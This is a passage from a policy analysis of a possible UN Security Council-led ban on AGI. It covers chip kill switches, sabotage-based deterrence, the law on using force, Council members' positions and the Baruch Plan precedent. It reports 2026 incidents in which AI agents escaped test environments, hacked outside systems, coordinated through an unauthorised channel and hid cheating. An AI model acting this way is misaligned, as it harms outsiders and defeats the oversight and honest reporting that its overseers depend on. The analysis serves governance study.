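Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors could require registered chips to be switched off, and the governing council might also be able to disable them remotely. They also mention stronger options not included in the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or countries could keep important AI infrastructure in a third country that could seize it. Chips could also need regular permission from several countries to keep running. If permission had to be renewed weekly, 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP after the last approval.

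These measures would work much faster than sanctions, but they would miss undeclared chips that lacked the necessary hardware. A government might also use a kill switch as leverage in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and a hacker who gained control of one could shut down services that hospitals and banks depend on. Destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them would reduce these risks, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI.

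Hotlines would help if an innocent training run looked like a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials set up direct lines for AI and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Washington and Moscow set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A call takes minutes, but it is useful only if the caller can check the answer.

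If the governing council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, a party could take such action on its own if it had credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, was trying to build superintelligence.

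The draft requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, with as little harm to civilians as practical. The attacking state must publicly announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. In return, other parties promise not to retaliate. The governing council reviews each action afterwards, though the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

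### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such attacks could restrain the great powers without a treaty. A state that raced towards superintelligence would endanger its rivals if it lost control of the AI, and could use it to dominate them if it kept control. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project either way, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

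They describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training or making its chips fail more often. A state could then openly attack a data centre or its power plant, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. A developer could build underground for protection, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers might still get in.

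One objection to MAIM is that rivals may not know when to act. Progress towards superintelligence happens inside computers and may speed up suddenly, so it is harder to detect than a nuclear attack. A government could attack a harmless project, or wait for certainty and act too late. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this MAIM's observability problem. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied to critics that deterrence is still the best option available. The inspections that rivals could demand of each other under the original proposal would also partly address the problem. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections, reporting whether a project followed the rules without revealing its secrets. If that worked, the result would resemble a verified treaty without either side signing one.

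It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. An AI developer could recover faster than Iran did by restarting from a saved copy of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that saboteurs could hide their work among the ordinary faults of a large training run. This would lower the risk of retaliation but also weaken the deterrent, because a developer that blamed faulty software would not know it had been warned.

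Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that the standoff must be maintained. They want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build large data centres away from cities, and perhaps share off-switches. They see the standoff as temporary, giving states time to develop verification. It also depends on leaders taking superintelligence seriously. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would not risk a conflict to stop a rival's project, so the rival would have little to fear.

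### Force without the Council's approval

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Council can authorise it, or a state can defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require a state to strike first. Many lawyers accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later, and a training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. A developer that lost control of its AI by accident would not have intended harm.

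The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, is discouraging. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, to stop Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 but imposed no penalty. The prospect of a similar resolution might not deter a government that was convinced superintelligence would kill everyone.

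A treaty could improve the legal position if its parties consented in advance to such attacks on their own territory. Scher and colleagues' draft partly does this by including a promise not to retaliate, though lawyers would probably dispute whether a state could later withdraw its consent. The promise would not bind countries that had not joined. The law is less clear on cyberattacks. One that destroys equipment may count as a use of force, while one that only corrupts a training run may not, though many governments would still call it a violation of sovereignty.

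The risk of escalation depends on the target. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Chinese leaders would have to decide within hours whether the attack was as limited as Washington said, possibly while their communications were failing. They might also suspect that its real aim was to preserve an American lead in AI. Publicly naming the targets, as the draft requires, would help only if Chinese leaders believed the announcement.

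Force can also make a programme harder to monitor. Inspectors lost access to Iraq for almost four years after the 1998 bombing, and to Iran's most sensitive material after the attacks of June 2025. An AI programme might recover more easily than a nuclear one. The missiles could destroy all 10,000 chips in the converted factory, but if someone had already copied the model weights onto a portable drive, the state could continue the work on other chips at a site inspectors had not found.

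## Where the Council's members stand on AI

Whether the Council could lead a ban on AGI depends on how its members would vote, especially the five with a veto. Until September 2026, Council members had mostly discussed AI as a military technology and as a tool for the UN's work. Since then, they have spoken more directly about losing human control of AI.

### The meetings of 2024 and 2025

The United States called the Council's second formal meeting on AI, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired on 19 December 2024. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists Guterres, Yann LeCun of Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as the briefers. Guterres told members that AI was outpacing efforts to govern it, and many speakers wanted more international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). Zhang's *AI is not a cake for a small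 group of people* (2024) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed "discriminatory barriers" and did not want a few countries to decide how AI was governed.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting on 24 September 2025. By then members broadly agreed that misuse of AI could threaten peace, but Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found them divided over the Council's role. Some wanted the Council to follow the technology closely enough to anticipate threats. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia was particularly worried that the Council would pre-empt talks already under way in those bodies.

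Bengio warned the meeting that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to make it reliably follow instructions. The American delegate replied that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* identifies him as Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the fixations that endanger progress, according to the summary in United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Nine months earlier, under President Biden, the United States had brought the subject to the Council.

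### The AI agents that escaped their tests

On 23 September 2026 France used its month as president to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The main subject was uncontrollable AI, which Colbourn had complained in 2023 received about 1 per cent of the air time.

A series of incidents with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, had made the subject urgent. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions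 by the agents over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes other cases. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes shared software for programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

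These incidents are stronger evidence than the forecasts and laboratory tests that supporters of a ban had relied on. The agents escaped environments designed to contain them and harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the tests. Still, a five-day intrusion is far from the permanent loss of control that Colbourn fears, and a government could reasonably conclude that the right response is safer testing by companies rather than a ban on AGI.

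The incidents also attracted attention outside the Council. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Two days before the Council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, neither of which was on the Council, declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

### What Bengio and the company heads requested

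According to Stanciuc, Bengio told ambassadors that the agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other computer systems and altered their answers to hide cheating. He said a person who did the same would be committing crimes. He knew many people dismissed the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the evidence.

He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI. On the companies' claim that competition forces them to race, he said: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The companies could slow down together, but a company that slowed down alone would achieve little.

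The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also addressed the Council. Their requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped on standards and incident reporting but differed in emphasis.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. He also asked for a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. A treaty that made this principle law would ban AGI until that evidence existed. But Altman presented it as a duty of companies and did not propose that the Council judge the evidence.

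Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI might match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years. He told the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that affect global security.

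Amodei's proposed ban would probably be the easiest to pass, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to make biological weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. The ban would add the most to these rules if it required AI companies to test their models and block dangerous requests, but it would not stop anyone from building AGI.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hit by the July attack, suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents had done. He thought the greatest risk was that attackers would have different access to powerful AI than defenders, and a few companies or countries different access than everyone else. He therefore wanted more open-source AI, which conflicts with non-proliferation. He also warned against stories about AI that rely on fear and science fiction.

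### The United States

Kratsios again represented the United States. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and instead offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. The United States was willing to discuss AI at the Council, but its opposition to global governance rules out an AGI treaty run by the Council and most weaker forms of international control.

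President Trump's own statements varied more. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 22 September, the day before the Council met, he told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any international scheme to govern AI. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

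By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

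Over these two months Trump moved from dismissing the danger to accepting some safeguards, but he did not accept international control. One of his main objections to slowing down is that China would catch up. A treaty that stopped both countries equally would answer that objection if inspectors could verify it, though Trump has not said he would accept one.

### China

Fu Cong called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for developing countries to have a greater say. He wanted governments to coordinate their rules and technical standards, and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks. He said people must always make the final decision when AI is used for military purposes.

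This is much closer than the American position to what supporters of a treaty want, but Fu did not ask for the Security Council to take charge. China's preference for the UN could lead to a convention negotiated in the General Assembly, where it has no veto but can count on support from many developing countries. China has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu described as the first intergovernmental body for AI.

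Fu's views on trade would complicate non-proliferation. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. He was clearly referring to American restrictions, but a treaty that denied chips to countries outside it would also restrict those countries' choices. China might accept such controls if it helped run them, as it would under MIRI's draft. Persuading China to join a system based on the current American rules would be harder.

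Fu's predecessor, Zhang Jun, told the Council in July 2023 that humankind needed the ability to pause AI. Xinhua's account of Fu's 2026 speech includes no similar appeal.

### Russia

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to the Council as a forum. He said Western countries dominated it and might use it to impose rules that protected their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be heard. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports the speech in detail.

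Repkin wanted specialised bodies with more member countries than the Council to handle the subject. He suggested discussing AI-enabled cyberattacks in the UN's new permanent mechanism on information security, and autonomous weapons in the expert group that meets in Geneva. Earlier in September, that group had adopted by consensus a report containing a working definition of autonomous weapons, and he did not want the Council to undermine its work. He did not suggest a forum for limiting the training of AGI.

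He agreed that people must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide how. His examples, mostly about weapons, included making systems more reliable, limiting what they target and where they operate, and being able to switch them off in time. Russia would accept international talks if they were between governments, open to all and based on consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia block a treaty text, much as it can veto a resolution in the Council.

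### The United Kingdom

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the companies' warnings could not be ignored "because they are right." But he proposed to act through the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United Kingdom will chair the group in 2027. Miliband wanted a single set of global standards to make AI development safe.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham had announced the plan at the General Assembly the day before. According to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), he said common principles and standards should give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for AI's risks.

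The plan became more specific on 30 November, when Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and for the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
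- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. A Foreign Office minister said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that after the summit the government will announce its full priorities for its G20 presidency.

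If Burnham's principle were enforced strictly, nobody could build an AGI that people might be unable to control. But the guardrails assume that companies will keep developing AI under supervision. The G20 includes all five permanent members of the Council, but its leaders' agreements are not legally binding. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House in December, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the British plan needs the support of the United States and China.

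### France

France went furthest in connecting AI with the Council's responsibilities. It argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more accessible. This argument follows the reasoning of Resolution 1540, so it supports controls on misuse better than it supports a general ban.

Barrot compared the present with the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI "to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports him as saying that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

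Barrot came closer to a conditional ban than the other permanent members did, because a rule that tied the pace of development to that of safety research could require a pause. But he did not propose a limit on training or say who would decide that development was moving too fast.

### Elected members

Even if all five permanent members agreed on a resolution, it would still need the support of at least four elected members. Their statements in September 2025 suggest several would be open to international rules. Panama's foreign minister urgently called for a regulatory framework covering the development and deployment of AI. Greece's prime minister urged the Council to "govern the age of AI" as it had once done for nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and companies could do to everyone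 else.

Other members were more concerned with military AI or unequal access. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI makes it easier to start wars and leaves less time for diplomacy. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said Africa would not become a "lab rat" for the technology. These governments might support an AGI treaty that restrained the richest companies, but they might not if it also kept advanced chips out of poorer countries.

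On 31 December 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members (Slovenia, Denmark, Greece and France) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as recognising both AI's potential and the risks of irresponsible use. The Council discussed AI again in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*.

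The Council terms of Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia end in December 2026. Half of the elected seats change hands every year, so supporters of a treaty could lose votes before they finish negotiating the text.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

While the Council was discussing global rules, the United States and China were working on a smaller agreement. On 20 September 2026, just after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

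At their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments also planned a meeting in November on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House said the next round of talks would take place by November (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). The US calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'*).

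In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel would carry warnings about serious incidents involving either country's superintelligence models, and the governments would share good practice in testing, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes. The Trump administration seems to use "superintelligence" loosely for advanced AI. Under a strict reading, the channel might not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

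The November talks were still pending on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements had not explained which incidents would warrant an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Without an agreed threshold, either government could stay silent about an embarrassing incident and say it was not serious enough to report.

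The channel resembles the hotline that Scher and colleagues recommend, but they also want each country to tell the other about major training runs in advance. The two governments would use the new channel to report incidents after they had begun, and the announced terms do not limit what either country may build. The channel matters more as evidence of what the two governments will accept, since they agreed, during a trade dispute and without the UN, to share some information about AI safety.

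### Guterres's appeal in November

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, methods for evaluating and verifying its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by credible and independent oversight".

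He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also warned of an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states.

Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and that the countries with the most capable AI had the greatest responsibility. But he directed states to build cooperation through the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. He called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while for frontier AI he asked for a framework with independent oversight. That framework could become the basis for an inspectorate, but it is much weaker than a prohibition.

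### Talking, common standards and a ban

Governments that support "AI governance" may mean very different things by it. Discussing AI commits them to almost nothing. Common standards and incident reporting would place some burdens on companies but let them keep developing more capable models. A ban on AGI would require the leading companies to give up their main goal.

| Permanent member | Discussing AI at the UN | Common standards and incident reporting | A ban on AGI |
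|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Takes part, but opposes any move towards global governance | Agreed to an incident channel and talks on testing with China | Opposes even a pause |
| China | Wants the UN to be the main channel | Supports coordinated standards and agreed to the incident channel | Has not backed one |
| Russia | Prefers specialised forums to the Council | Wants each state to decide how to keep AI under human control | Has not backed one |
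| United Kingdom | Supports it, but is acting mainly through the G20 | Wants global standards, prompt reporting and independent checks | Has not backed one |
| France | Brought AI safety to the Council | Wants common rules and stronger oversight | Has not backed one |

No permanent member had backed a ban on AGI by early December 2026. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligent AI did not represent either government's policy. If the United States remained opposed, it could veto a binding Council resolution even if the other four permanent members came to support a ban.

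Council members could agree more easily on reporting incidents. Bengio and all three company heads asked for more reporting, the United Kingdom wants it in the Manchester Compact, and the United States and China have accepted a limited version. The Council could ask every state to report serious incidents under a common definition. The United States might still object if a UN body collected the reports, because its agreement with China keeps the information between the two governments.

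Some campaigners for stricter controls have also sought action outside the Council. After the September meeting, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt to the most dangerous AI capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. He asked every country to impose the halt through its own laws and to bar companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. Governments could start doing this without a Council vote, though a company barred from one market could continue its research in another.

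## Arguments for and against putting the Council in charge

Governments could change their minds about a ban, perhaps after an AI incident much worse than the attack on Hugging Face, but supporters would still have to show that the Council was a better choice to lead it than the alternatives.

### The case for the Council

Colbourn's 2023 appeal did not set out why the Council should lead, but the case for it rests on five premises:

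1. A ban on AGI has to bind every state, because a developer anywhere could cause the disaster.
2. Only the Council can bind states that do not consent.
3. The United States and China both sit on it.
4. It can impose sanctions and authorise force.
5. It can act faster than a treaty conference.

A ban would eventually have to cover every state, but it could start with fewer. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States and China both stopped, other developers would need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could use that time to bring in other countries, though better algorithms would let those developers catch up sooner.

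In law, only the Council can bind a state that refuses to consent. A treaty binds only its parties, and the General Assembly can mostly just make recommendations. But a state may ignore a legal duty, as North Korea has, or give in to pressure without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper critical of restricting access to AI models, suggests that states in an AI agreement could respond to serious violations by imposing export controls and cutting off access to shared computing. They could do the same to a state that had never joined. A Council decision would add the most if the target could buy chips from other states, because those states would also have a legal duty to stop the sales.

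The Council's advantage is that American and Chinese diplomats already meet there all year, under voting rules that both countries accept. Membership alone does not set it apart, because both countries also belong to the General Assembly and the G20, and they can meet bilaterally. However, the Council lacks several countries that are important to chip production. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have no seat in 2026, and Taiwan is not a UN member.

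The Council's most distinctive powers are imposing sanctions and authorising force. If a small state built a secret data centre and sanctions failed, the Council could make it lawful to destroy the site. A coalition that attacked without the Council's approval might be condemned, as Israel was for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. These powers are much less useful against the leading developers. The Council would not authorise an attack on a nuclear-armed permanent member, and few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China.

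The Council acts quickly only when its permanent members agree. It passed a binding resolution on terrorism seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001. It moved far more slowly on small arms. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) notes that the Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and passed its first general resolution on them in 2013. Meanwhile, states adopted a programme against the illegal trade in these weapons in 2001, at a conference the General Assembly had called only the year before.

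These premises make a good case for using the Council to extend a ban that the United States and China have already accepted, but a weak one for using it to start one. The Council cannot act until both countries agree, and once they agree, they can start a ban without it.

### Judges in their own case

The veto would do more damage to an AGI ban than it does to the nuclear regime. Most of the states that IAEA inspectors watch have no veto, whereas the companies closest to AGI are in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London, and France's leading AI company, Mistral, is in Paris. All four countries have a veto, so the states with the most to hide could block action against themselves.

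The Council's permanent members could also protect their allies. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on how institutions could stop harmful uses of AI, describes this as one of the main weaknesses of the nuclear regime and draws the lesson that AI rules should prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves.

A May 2022 vote on North Korea shows how a veto can block technical rules along with the rest of a resolution. The United States proposed new sanctions, including on the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation linked to North Korean intelligence. The draft also called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyberattacks that helped pay for the weapons programme. According to Security Council Report, the wording on cyberattacks had strong support during the negotiations. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, but China and Russia vetoed it, so the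 rules on hacking failed too. A widely supported rule on AI chips could fail the same way if it were part of a resolution about Iran or Taiwan.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to remove the veto from a similar regime in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. It proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself, because the group did not think inspections would be enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the plan as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

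Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, added penalties to the plan. He presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Governments would agree in advance on how to punish offences such as owning a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. There would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Baruch's main reason was speed. He warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", as he thought a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months.

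Baruch's audience responded warmly, but many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", as TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a different plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the two. Under Gromyko's plan, states would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the Council's veto would still apply.

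Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Gromyko wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone had shown that controls worked. Baruch wanted Soviet uranium surveyed at the start, but the United States would keep its bombs until the system was running. The United States could have learned what uranium the Soviet Union had and then backed out, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

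According to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Soviet Union also objected that the new authority would be independent of the Council and would decide by majority vote, when the United States and its friends held most of the votes. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The same week, Baruch said the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*.

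The two sides moved closer on inspection. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In December the General Assembly agreed unanimously that no veto should apply to day-to-day control and inspection. But they had not settled who would punish a violator, as Truman acknowledged in a February 1947 report (Truman Library, 1947).

At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

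The dispute over the veto was probably not the main reason the Baruch Plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected their monopoly to last for years. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have stopped building the bomb.

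Some of Baruch's American critics thought the veto hardly mattered. Dean Acheson of the State Department and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the UN would collapse anyway. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, added that the other countries would then be free to respond as they chose, even with war. Likewise, if China discovered that the United States was secretly training a superintelligence, its leaders would not wait for a vote. The argument is less convincing for breaches that are small, disputed, or committed by an ally of a great power. War would be out of proportion in such cases, so other governments would need an official finding and joint sanctions.

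An AGI treaty could easily repeat Baruch's mistake over who goes first, because a freeze on new training would leave American companies with the best models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Washington and Beijing could reduce this problem by exchanging chip registers on the same day and starting the cap at the same time. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws the broader lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even for humanity's benefit.

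The comparison with 1946 has limits, and one failure cannot show that such plans always fail. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build AI, that it is worth more to the economy than atomic energy was then, and that its dangers are harder to see than the ruins of Hiroshima. These differences make agreement harder. But China is now only months behind the United States, so a freeze would be less one-sided than Baruch's plan. A government that secretly built an uncontrollable AI would also endanger its own people, unlike one that secretly built a bomb. That should make cheating less attractive to leaders who believe in the danger.

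### Whether great powers need a veto

Supporters of the Council can reply that great powers join only bodies they can block, so a regime without a veto would lose the members it most needs. The International Criminal Court is good evidence for this, since its prosecutor can open cases without the Council's permission and the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out. MIRI designed its draft agreement from scratch, yet its *Summary* (2026) still includes a veto for both the United States and China. If people who fear extinction still see a need for these vetoes, moving the regime outside the UN would not remove the problem.

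The reply goes too far, though, because great powers sometimes accept rules they cannot block. All five permanent members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no single state can stop a challenge inspection. The United States and China also joined the World Trade Organization, where a country that lost a case could not block the ruling on its own. But great powers may find other ways to obstruct such rules if rulings harm their interests. The United States later refused to approve new WTO appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear cases.

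Under the chemical weapons treaty, the most serious cases go to the Security Council, where the permanent members keep their vetoes. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached much the same position in their atomic energy talks by the end of 1946. They accepted that no country could veto inspections, but they did not agree to give up the veto over punishment. An AGI treaty could reasonably aim for the same arrangement, since an official finding of a violation would be useful even without a penalty.

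### Ways around the veto

Negotiators could also weaken the veto over punishment with a snapback rule, but governments could misuse it against rivals. If one government could trigger snapback alone, the United States might use it against China in a dispute over Taiwan, or China against the United States. Requiring a finding by the technical agency first would make misuse harder, but it would also put the agency under heavy political pressure.

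Automatic sanctions would go further by letting the agency's findings trigger penalties. The IAEA has no such power, as Wasil and colleagues note. For AGI, the Council could decide in advance that all chip exports to a state would stop within a few days if the agency's board found that it had broken the compute cap. The permanent members would vote once, before they knew who the violator would be. Baruch wanted something similar in 1946, with penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible".

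The main risk of automatic sanctions is punishing a country by mistake. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres a year and wrongly reported one in 500, two false reports a year would trigger sanctions against the operators' countries. An independent panel could review each finding within a week or two, though a violator could use that time to finish training. The sanctions would also work best against countries that import their chips. A chip embargo would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, and its effect on China would shrink as China's own chip industry grows.

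A simpler remedy is a promise not to use the veto. In 2015 a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct under which Council members pledge not to vote against credible action to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 governments support it, including France and the United Kingdom, but the United States, Russia and China do not. A similar pledge on AGI would probably attract the permanent members least likely to use their veto. Like the code, it would not be legally binding, so a government could break it on the most important votes.

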